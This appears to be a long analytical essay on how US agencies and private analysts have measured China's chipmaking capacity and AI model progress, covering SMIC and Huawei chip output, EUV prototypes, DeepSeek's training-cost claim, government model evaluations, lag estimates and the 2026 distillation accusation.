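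SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips by July 2022, and possibly a year earlier. TechInsights found one in a Bitcoin-mining machine, and announced in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* that the chip was the most advanced SMIC product it had seen. Newspapers treated the discovery as a shock, but the trade journalist Peter Clarke wrote in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that informed people in the industry had fully expected it, because a Chinese designer had already announced a completed chip design for the process. TSMC had also mass-produced 7-nanometre chips by 2018 without EUV machines, so everyone in the business knew it was possible.

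In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed much broader controls, partly to push Chinese factories back to older generations of chips. On 29 August 2023, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China. A teardown by TechInsights and Bloomberg News showed that SMIC had made the phone's main processor with an improved 7-nanometre process. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* records officials' reactions. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the government would seek more information. On 19 September Raimondo said there was "no evidence" that China could make such chips at scale. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, led a letter complaining that the export-control bureau couldn't write or enforce effective rules.

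Part of this surprise was political. Specialists had known for a year that SMIC had a 7-nanometre process, but the minister's visit, the patriotic coverage in Chinese state media and the timing turned a technical step into public defiance of Washington. But the phone also provided new evidence of SMIC's abilities. A phone processor is harder to make than a mining chip because it needs dense blocks of memory, and Huawei would have been unlikely to build its most important phone around a chip that it could get only in small numbers.

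Many industry experts misjudged this too. Some doubted that SMIC could keep up 7-nanometre production with its existing machines, and one estimate put yield as low as 15 per cent. Patel and colleagues called a similar figure of 10 per cent "nonsense". By early 2025, CSIS's sources put SMIC's yield for phone processors at between 50 and 70 per cent. People who expected the chip to remain rare were mistaken, though the low estimates may have been right in 2023, since factories improve with practice.

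The government had the suppliers' licence applications, and trade journalists had published the other relevant facts, so the record of 2022 does not suggest a failure of collection. Analysis may have failed because nobody in government put these facts together. Or officials may have known what the machines could do and approved the sales anyway, which would be a failure to use the intelligence. The second explanation is plausible because a reviewer who followed the "uniquely required" wording had little reason to refuse a licence.

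The evidence about 2023 is less clear. Sullivan's request for more information suggests that he had no full assessment of the chip, though a national security adviser might say the same even if he had one. Raimondo's statement could mean that analysts had looked for signs of large-scale production and found none, or that nobody had looked carefully. An investigator would need whatever the agencies wrote about SMIC between July 2022 and August 2023 to determine which explanations are right.

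### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

American rules had barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights opened one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors and found a die that TSMC had made. Huawei had ordered the dies through other companies that hid its role. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of them, enough for a million of Huawei's two-die Ascend 910C processors before losses in packaging.

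Until then, an analyst who knew how many Ascend processors Huawei was selling could easily have overestimated SMIC, because if TSMC made some of the dies, sales were a weaker measure of what Chinese factories could do. The same doubt arose a year later, when a trade publication reported that SMIC had started volume production of 5-nanometre chips. *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), in American Affairs, reports rumours in China that the real source was once again TSMC, through third parties. It also says that no clear teardown of a commercial product with a 5-nanometre SMIC chip was known in early 2026.

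This episode looks more like a failure of collection than the other three do. If half the dies on each wafer worked, TSMC would have processed about 50,000 wafers to make the two million dies, for customers that had no obvious need for so many AI chips. TSMC had the design files and the names of its customers, and a comparison with an earlier Huawei chip might have exposed the scheme. No published account shows that an American agency knew about it before the dies reached China. An agency may have known and kept quiet to protect a source, but in that case officials let Huawei build a stockpile that undermined their own policy.

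The government did not tighten the rules for contract chipmakers until January 2025, and it was also slow to restrict memory. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that Washington planned to stop sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to all of China, but the ban took effect only in December. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei used the time to stockpile enough HBM, mostly from Samsung, for at least a year of its planned production. Better intelligence would not have helped, because officials had in effect told the buyer their plans and then waited four months to act.

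### How many AI chips Huawei could make in 2025

On 12 June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, gave Congress an official estimate that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000". Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported the estimate, and *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes his words. He also warned that China was catching up quickly and that the figure should not give anyone a false sense of security.

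His estimate was far below what Chinese factories could make in principle. CSIS calculated that about 80 Ascend dies fit on a wafer. Its sources said 20 per cent of the dies worked fully and 75 per cent of the two-die processors survived packaging. In early 2025 SMIC was running about 20,000 wafers a month through its 7-nanometre process, and it hoped to reach 50,000 by the end of the year. The table applies the formula to these inputs and some alternatives, on the assumption that packaging losses stay the same and there is enough memory for every processor.

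| Assumption | Wafers a month for AI chips | Good dies per wafer | Finished two-die processors a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity in early 2025 | 20,000 | 16 | 1.4 million |
| The same, with a yield of 40 per cent | 20,000 | 32 | 2.9 million |
| SMIC's target for the end of 2025, kept up for a year | 50,000 | 16 | 3.6 million |
| American Affairs' inputs for 2026 | 8,300 | 30 | 1.1 million |
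| Wafers needed to match Kessler's figure | 2,800 | 16 | 200,000 |

The Financial Times reported the 40 per cent yield in February 2025. CSIS's sources said the newspaper was wrong, and CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted chips that worked only at reduced performance. Some indirect evidence supports the higher figure. In 2023 Patel and colleagues had heard that SMIC's wafers had about 0.14 fatal flaws per square centimetre. An Ascend die covers 6.66 square centimetres, so the yield formula from the first section gives 39 per cent. A yield of 20 per cent would require 0.24 flaws per square centimetre. Both figures rest on what unnamed people told an analyst, not on published test data.

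The yield dispute changes the result only by a factor of two. The number of wafers available for AI chips matters much more, because SMIC also has to make processors for Huawei's phones and chips for other customers. Industry analysts expected Huawei to sell 60 million phones in 2024, most or all with SMIC processors. About 600 phone processors fit on a wafer. At a yield of 50 per cent, making 60 million would take about 16,700 wafers a month, leaving 3,300 of SMIC's 20,000 for everything else. If all 3,300 went to AI chips, Huawei would get about 240,000 AI processors a year, close to Kessler's number. At a phone-chip yield of 70 per cent, the remaining wafers would be enough for about 580,000.

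So Kessler's figure was plausible for processors made entirely in China, as long as SMIC's capacity stayed at its early-2025 level. It looks too low if he meant to count processors that Huawei assembled from its TSMC dies. That stockpile alone was enough for about 750,000 processors after packaging losses, although Huawei may have used some of the dies before 2025 or kept some for later. Kessler said "production capacity", which could include or exclude these processors. Since government officials had already told CSIS about the TSMC dies, leaving them out by mistake would have been a failure of analysis rather than collection.

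The setting may also have influenced Kessler. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's hearing notice, *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget* (2025), shows that he was there to discuss his bureau's budget and the "AI arms race". A low estimate suggested that the controls were working, and a warning about China's progress helped make the case for more money. These incentives don't show that he skewed the estimate, but they are a good reason to ask for the inputs.

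Estimates for 2026 are just as hard to compare. American Affairs gives an upper limit of 3 million AI chips, based on 100,000 wafers with 30 good dies each. That figure assumes the 100,000 wafers are a full year's supply, or about 8,300 a month. But the article also puts China's total advanced capacity at close to 100,000 wafers by the end of 2026, apparently per month. It also says the number of AI chips could be much higher if SMIC used all its advanced tools to make them.

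David Feith, a former National Security Council official who favours strict controls, gave senators a very different number in June 2026. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei's 2026 output would equal 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. These figures measure computing power rather than the number of chips. Feith also said that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. If that ratio applies to the B300, Huawei would be making roughly 300,000 to 1.3 million chips.

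Huawei has confirmed that it can't meet demand. At its September 2026 conference, it brought forward the release of its next training chip by nine months and admitted that supply was still short, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). Huawei executive Eric Xu also said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). This is weaker evidence of large output than it seems, because restrictions on both sides had cut Nvidia's sales there.

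Memory may now be the tighter limit, and an analyst who counted only processor dies would miss it. According to an American Affairs article, CXMT is the only company in mainland China with a well-documented path to making HBM in useful quantities, and it is likely to make mostly older types in 2026. The article recommends starting from confirmed deliveries of machines and shipments to customers, then deducting generously for losses.

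### The prototype EUV machine

An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. The tin turns into a hot plasma that gives off extreme ultraviolet light, and a series of extremely smooth mirrors directs the light onto the wafer. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, but the technology didn't produce commercial chips until almost two decades later.

In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. According to two people with knowledge of the project, the machine was completed in early 2025 and produced EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip. Former ASML engineers had worked on it under false names. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In April 2025, when the prototype was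 already running, ASML's chief executive had said that China would need "many, many years" to develop such technology.

He may still turn out to be right, because a prototype is a long way from a production machine. Reuters' sources said the team had struggled to get mirrors as good as those of Carl Zeiss, ASML's German supplier. American Affairs adds obstacles that Reuters left out, including the light-sensitive coatings, the nearly flawless masks that carry the pattern and the specialised machines that draw those masks. According to the article, the team probably did produce EUV light, but industry observers had seen no independent proof. Some of these observers were more optimistic, saying that the prototype was finished earlier than Reuters reported and that the toolmaker SiCarrier had already spent a year building a production line around it.

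In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a second, much more public project, an EUV light source that it said had 90 per cent domestic parts. The device produced 15 watts and was three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML's early production machines had light sources of about 250 watts and exposed around 125 wafers an hour. If speed rises in proportion to power and everything else is equal, a 15-watt machine would expose seven or eight wafers an hour.

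South Korean specialists were unimpressed. Ahn Jin-ho, who studies EUV technology at Hanyang University, suspected that the announcement was partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless. Another professor said that state-backed projects were under pressure to show results and attract money. Jo (2026) reported in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubted China could build a viable machine within the next decade. Their scepticism about publicity is sensible, since a start-up that needs investors has a reason to show a weak prototype. But it is little help in judging the Shenzhen team, which is hiding its work, because a secret state project may keep quiet about a good prototype.

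China has made more practical progress with the older generation of lithography machines, the deep ultraviolet (DUV) type that SMIC uses for its 7-nanometre chips. A source told Potkin that a state-owned company called Aishengna has started producing them (*China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, July 2026). The Information, a technology news site, reported a plan for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's. Aishengna has no website, but someone who knew to look could have found it through corporate records, which name its two state-owned shareholders, and recruitment records, which show that it shares an address with a start-up that was already testing such a machine.

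No official American estimate from before December 2025 is public, so it is unknown whether American intelligence missed the EUV prototype that Reuters reported. The project's secrecy would make a failure of collection understandable, but reporters still found people willing to describe the work. There was also public evidence of Chinese work on EUV. A group in Shanghai led by Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology, had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, and a Chinese optics institute was advertising uncapped salaries for lithography researchers. Early in 2025, CSIS had described Huawei's secretive work on EUV in Shenzhen and Shanghai. An agency could have used this material to warn that China was making a serious attempt, but not that a machine was already producing light.

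### Private analysts as a benchmark

In several of these cases, a private company or news organisation published the facts before the government did, so its work sets a minimum standard for the agencies. For example, a secret assessment of SMIC written in late 2023 should have been at least as good as the SemiAnalysis report, which any subscriber could read.

That report got several important things right. It said that the restrictions on lithography machines would not stop SMIC from making 7-nanometre chips in volume, and it identified the permitted models SMIC could use. It also warned that SMIC was telling suppliers that machines were for 28-nanometre production and then using them for 7-nanometre chips. In 2025 CSIS reported that two other Chinese chip companies had misled American suppliers in a similar way, by saying that they would use equipment only for older chips and had no ties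 to Huawei. The equipment ended up at SMIC.

Its forecasts now look less accurate. Patel and colleagues expected a true 5-nanometre chip from Huawei and SMIC in 2025 or 2026, with large AI chips soon after. As of early 2026, no teardown had clearly shown such a chip, which doesn't refute the forecast but suggests they overestimated China's speed. They also calculated that 30,000 wafers a month, at a 50 per cent yield, could produce more than 10 million dies a year of the size Nvidia uses in its H100. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves no wafers for phones, and Chinese companies had not shown they could reach that yield on large dies.

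Private analysts have their own biases. SemiAnalysis sells research to investors, who value dramatic conclusions more than cautious ones, and its report ended with a list of ways to stop China's chip industry "in its tracks". ASML's chief executive had customers and shareholders to reassure. CSIS's figures come from anonymous sources, some of whom may have been lobbying for stricter or looser rules. TechInsights's microscope findings are more reliable because a competitor can buy the same product and check them.

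The agencies should be able to do better than outside analysts on yield and secret projects, where a source inside a factory or an intercepted test report would settle questions that outsiders can only debate. They have less of an advantage in taking chips apart, so they could buy published teardowns or pay a laboratory to open a particular product, and save their own sources for information that teardowns can't provide.

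China's Commerce Ministry put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies, for its reporting on the TSMC dies. That probably won't keep TechInsights from getting Chinese phones, which are sold in shops around the world. But Huawei's AI servers go mostly to Chinese companies, so anyone who wants to take one apart may soon need an intelligence agency's help to get it.

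## Measuring foreign progress in AI

American officials can test a Chinese AI model far more easily than they can inspect a Chinese chip plant. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can download the model and test it. But the results cover only what the developer chose to release, and they reveal little about how it trained the model or how many copies it can run. Analysts therefore also look at computing power, staff and how much the models are used.

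### Chips, electricity and people

A rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. Outsiders can get the number of parameters from an open-weight model's files, but usually only the developer knows how many tokens it used. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with 3 trillion parameters, in October 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). If an analyst assumed that it was trained on 20 trillion tokens and the true number was 40 trillion, the compute estimate would be half the true figure. The formula also leaves out the later stages of training, in which the model is trained by attempting problems.

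A count of chips gives an upper limit on how much AI training a country can do. For China, the count has to include Huawei's output, Nvidia chips that companies bought legally, smuggled chips, and chips that companies rent in foreign data centres. The count doesn't show how the chips are used. A company with 10,000 of them might use them to train a series of new models or to answer customers' questions all year.

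Large data centres are hard to hide, and they take long enough to build that construction gives early notice of a developer's plans. At the ratio used earlier for cooling units, a site with a 500-megawatt connection could run about 350,000 AI chips. But Huawei's chips do less work per unit of electricity than Nvidia's, so an analyst who doesn't know which chips are inside could badly overestimate the site's computing power. Hourly meter readings would reveal more than a photograph, because they could help distinguish training, which keeps chips busy day and night, from serving customers, whose demand falls when they sleep.

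Other indicators favour different countries. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) summarises Stanford University's annual AI Index. China had 41 per cent of the top papers, but the United States had 50 models to China's 30 and attracted $285.9 billion of private investment. Private investment is a poor basis for comparison because Chinese developers also get state money and subsidised computing, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) noted in a joint report with the House committee on China.

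Published papers leave out what companies keep secret. CSIS found that American companies had already discovered some of the methods in DeepSeek's papers but had not published them, so an analyst who relied on papers would have given DeepSeek too much credit. Counting DeepSeek's American-trained researchers would have led an analyst to underestimate the company, because its technical team had studied and worked almost entirely in China.

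How widely a country uses AI may matter more than how good its best models are. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, medicine, research and government, rather than build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. If he is right, a Chinese factory that makes good use of a year-old model does more for China's goals than a laboratory with a slightly better one.

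But adoption is hard to measure, even in the United States. Congressional investigators asked Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor for documents about their use of Chinese models. They concluded that such models were already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use was hard to track because a company can download a model, adapt it and rename it. American analysts can't demand documents from Chinese companies. They track AI adoption by China's armed forces mostly through procurement notices, which show what a unit wanted to buy but rarely whether anyone uses it.

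### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek reported that it beat OpenAI's o1 on several tests. By 27 January, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

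Much of the background was already public in the press profiles, the SemiAnalysis articles, and interviews from 2023 with Liang Wenfeng, who founded both DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. Liang said that the fund had owned 1,000 AI chips by 2019 and had the computing power and money to pursue AGI. By mid-2022 High-Flyer had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, according to the Financial Times. Only four other Chinese companies had that many, and all were large technology firms. In May 2024 DeepSeek published a paper on V2, an earlier model that already used several of its cost-saving methods. In December it released V3, the model on which it built R1, with a detailed technical report.

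The fall in costs was predictable too. CSIS cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that better methods make training about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer who matches a rival's model a year later needs about a third of the compute. CSIS therefore thought it unsurprising that someone had matched the best American models of mid-2024 at low cost, though it was surprising that a Chinese laboratory had done it.

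At least a few people in the US government had noticed DeepSeek. The Cipher Brief mentions reports that Pentagon employees used its chatbot as early as autumn 2024. This doesn't show that any analyst had assessed the company, since the employees may just have been curious.

Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations later said they were surprised, as did many American AI developers. The Cipher Brief takes this as a sign that the agencies had not gone beyond initial research to issue a warning. That is a reasonable guess, but the agencies may have sent a warning that went unread. The timing made this more likely than usual, because a warning sent in December 2024 would have gone to officials who left office on the day R1 came out.

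A failure to collect the papers is the least likely explanation, since anyone could download them. But it is unknown whether an analyst read them, concluded that a Chinese laboratory was within several months of the best American ones, and passed that conclusion to a policymaker. Only the agencies' files from May 2024 to 20 January 2025 could settle this. It would be unfair to expect the agencies to have forecast the fall in Nvidia's share price, which depended on how investors interpreted the news.

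### Checking DeepSeek's cost claim

Investors were reacting partly to DeepSeek's claim that training its V3 model cost $5.576 million. Its V3 report stated that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which it priced at $2 each. Some commentators dismissed DeepSeek's results as propaganda, but an analyst could have checked the training figure in a few minutes.

According to the report, V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives

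$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. The chips worked for 2.788 million hours, or about 10¹⁰ seconds, so each performed

$$\frac{3.3 \times 10^{24}}{1.0 \times 10^{10}} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{14}$$

operations a second, or 330 trillion. The H800's theoretical peak is about 990 trillion a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. DeepSeek therefore claimed about a third of the peak, which is normal for a well-run laboratory. (It did much of the work in a faster 8-bit format, so it had some room to spare.) If it had claimed 200,000 hours instead, each chip would have needed to perform over 4,500 trillion operations a second, more than an H800 can manage in any format.

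The calculation shows that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other, but it doesn't prove them. Outsiders can check the parameters in the published files, but they have to trust DeepSeek on the tokens and hours. The calculation also can't show whether DeepSeek secretly used banned H100s, because the H100 does arithmetic as fast as the H800 and differs mainly in how quickly chips exchange data. The industry analyst Ben Thompson found better evidence in V3's design, since many of its unusual features make sense only for a developer whose chips exchange data slowly. That suggests DeepSeek had many H800s, though it may have had other chips as well.

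The $5.576 million covers only the final training run. DeepSeek said in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people repeated it as the cost of building the model. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers, almost 300 times as much, and owned about 50,000 chips of the H800's generation. If 10,000 of those were H800s, as SemiAnalysis believed, the V3 run would have taken about 3 per cent of the H800s' time over a year, leaving plenty of capacity for failed runs.

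By early January 2025, an analyst could have told the White House that the claimed cost was plausible for one training run but did not mean anyone could build a leading AI laboratory for $6 million. She could have added that the H800s, which Nvidia had sold to China legally until October 2023, were good enough to train such a model.

### Government tests of Chinese models

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main public tester of AI models. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own test results implied a lag of about two months.

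The table gives the percentage of tasks that three models solved on six of CAISI's nine tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
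| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

DeepSeek's model did well on the first three tests, which are public and widely used, but much worse on the last three, which do not appear in DeepSeek's report. One explanation is that developers report the tests on which their models do well. Another is that questions from public tests can end up in the training data, so a model may have seen the answers. Easy tests also hide the differences between good models, because all of them score close to 100 per cent. CAISI dealt with the selection problem by choosing its tests before it knew the results. Two of its nine tests used questions that were not public.

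To turn these scores into a single measure, CAISI borrowed a method from school exams called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

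CAISI's choices affect the result. It gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so a model's total could be much lower because its developer had little interest in one of those fields. It also limited how much text a model could process on the programming and hacking tasks, which may hurt a model that needs more text to reach the same answer. CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls, but it published its scores and an outline of its method. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly.

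CAISI's findings on cost changed between 2025 and 2026. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones in 2025, and found that DeepSeek's cost more and performed worse. By 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. An official who knew only the 2025 evaluation would misjudge why companies choose Chinese models.

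### How many months behind

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and has found that American companies made every leading model since 2023. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In a separate comparison, it found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. That comparison isn't limited to Chinese models, but Chinese developers make most of the strongest open-weight models.

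The newest figures concern hacking. In July 2026 British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), which includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The Chinese model scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

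Two months later, another Chinese company did much better. Anthropic's researchers found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), could build complete cyberattacks on its own (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic had announced its own first model with this ability, Claude Mythos Preview, five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model for cyber work.

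Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Franzen. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute compared the two models on three simulated networks. Neither model finished the hardest one. Mythos 5 dates from June, so the Chinese model was about four months behind when it came out in October, or five when Moonshot published the weights in November. However, Anthropic already had a more capable model than Mythos 5.

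| Estimate | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | About 8 |
| DeepSeek's results, as CAISI read them | The same | About 2 |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 on average |
| UK AISI, most of 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 6 to 10 |
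| UK AISI, July 2026 | The same | 4 to 7 |

Some of these estimates differ because they compare different models. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out within a few months of each other, yet one was far behind in hacking and the other was close to a recent American model. An estimate for "China" therefore depends heavily on which company released a model most recently.

The method of converting a gap in points into months also makes a large difference. Epoch AI's four-month lag for open-weight models corresponds to a gap of 8 points on its index. Epoch has found that the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so 8 points would take nearly seven months at that rate. OpenAI took about eight months to gain a similar number of points, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch presumably gets four months by counting from the date when a closed model first reached the open model's score. A large gap in points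 can then correspond to a short lag if the leaders have just made a big jump.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 describes a related problem. Developers release models every few months and two models rarely get the same score, so an analyst has to compare the Chinese model with a slightly better or slightly worse American one. The lag then looks shorter or longer than it is. The blogger prefers to draw a smooth trend line for each country and measure the distance between the lines, as CAISI did in its chart. This works best when a country has released many models and its progress has been steady.

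A percentage gap can also mislead, because its size depends on the test. The AI Index reported a 2.7 per cent gap between the top American and Chinese models, which Caixin Global described as near parity. But GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 6 percentage points on CAISI's science questions and by 33 on its abstract puzzles, although the same eight months separated the two models in both cases.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee concluded in November 2026 that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in fields such as cybersecurity. Their main example was GLM-5.3, which came five months after Mythos Preview. A change from six months to five is too small for any of these methods to detect reliably. The committees had stronger evidence for the danger, because the weights are public and users can remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing.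 A five-month lag is also less reassuring to defenders when the older model can already break into a company.

### The September 2026 accusation

Soon after R1 came out, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. Developers normally use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but American AI companies forbid customers to use it to build competing ones.

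On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal agency that helps companies defend their networks, made a much more detailed accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, often through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. The agencies said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the cost of the data obtained this way.

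The advisory lists the American models that several of the Chinese companies used, and sometimes what they used them for. For example, Moonshot allegedly trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. An American company could see suspicious requests in its own records, but those records alone would not show which Chinese model was trained on the answers. The agencies may therefore have had sources on the Chinese side, or they may have inferred the connection from dates and similarities between the models. Their company-by-company account does not include the evidence, such as account records or intercepted messages.

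Parts of the account are also careless. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after the original R1 and V3. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, which may explain some of the confusion. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and adapt.

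The boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work. The agencies based this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show that the companies valued the data but don't show how well they would have done without it. Even 10 billion tokens would be less than 0.1 per cent of V3's training data, but a small amount of good data can help a lot in the later stages of training. DeepSeek reported that it had greatly improved several smaller models with about 800,000 examples, most of which came from R1.

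Distillation cannot explain everything DeepSeek achieved. CSIS notes that researchers at American universities reproduced some of its results and that some of its methods were new. A company can both invent a cheaper way to train a model and train that model on a rival's answers.

China denied the accusation the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). In the quoted remarks, she did not address the claims about particular companies or models. Both governments were preparing for talks between Trump and Xi Jinping later that month, so each had reason to speak firmly. American AI companies, which had made similar accusations before, would benefit from restrictions on their Chinese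 competitors.

The dispute matters for measurement because a model that learned from an American one may score well even if its developer could not produce the next advance alone. CAISI's results fit this explanation, since a distilled model might do well on familiar tasks and worse on new ones, but leaked test questions would produce the same pattern. A better test may come if American companies block the requests. Distillation was probably important if the Chinese lag then grows from seven months to 12, but the agencies overstated their case if it barely changes.

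### Unreleased models

All these tests compare released models, but companies often finish a model months before they release it. Suppose American companies use their best models internally for four months before release, and Chinese companies for one month. If the public lag is seven months, the real lag is ten. If Chinese companies waited longer than American ones, the real lag would be shorter than seven months.

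Chinese developers may start to withhold more of their models. The House committees cited reports that Beijing had considered limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If it did, American testers would see only older models, and the gap would appear to widen even if Chinese laboratories were catching up. An analyst might suspect a hidden model if a large data centre had been busy for months without a new release, or if a military hacking unit suddenly became more capable. To learn how good the model was, an agency would probably need a source inside the laboratory or access to its internal test results.

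Even with an excellent source in Beijing, an analyst could not measure the gap between Chinese and American AI without also knowing what American laboratories had developed but not released. Because rules protect American companies from intelligence collection, she would generally have to ask them for this information, and they could refuse.

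## How careers, secrecy and daily deadlines shape analysis

A hypothetical CIA analyst follows one Chinese chip factory. The factory still buys about 1,000 blank wafers a month, but the company that packages its chips has doubled its orders of substrates, the small boards on which finished chips are mounted. The factory's recent chips also differ less from one another than its older ones. The analyst thinks the yield, the share of chips that work, has probably risen from 30 to 60 per cent. If she is right, the factory can make twice as many AI processors as export-control officials assume.

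This case is imaginary, but analysts do face the pressures that would help or hinder her finding. Most of the public evidence about these pressures comes from two works published in 2005.

*Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (2005), published by the CIA, is a study by the anthropologist Rob Johnston. He began work four days after the September 11 attacks in 2001. Over two years he watched 325 analysts at work and joined in some of their tasks. He also interviewed 489 people, including 345 new, serving or retired intelligence professionals and 18 policymakers and other senior customers. CIA staff introduced him to many of the interviewees, who then suggested others, so he may have heard too often from like-minded people. He tried to correct for this by also approaching strangers, and only four people refused. His method could identify pressures on analysts but not measure how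 many mistakes each pressure caused.

The other is *Analysis*, a chapter in the report of a presidential commission that investigated why the agencies had wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The commission saw the documents behind that judgement and interviewed hundreds of current and former officials. Because it was explaining a failure, the chapter is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often. Neither work covers analysts of the chip industry, and both are two decades old.

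### Short items and long studies

Many analysts believe promotion depends on how much they publish and whether senior officials notice it. A paragraph in the President's Daily Brief helps with both, so they have good reason to write paragraphs rather than long studies. As a result, the agencies produce more about this week's events than about slow changes in an industry.

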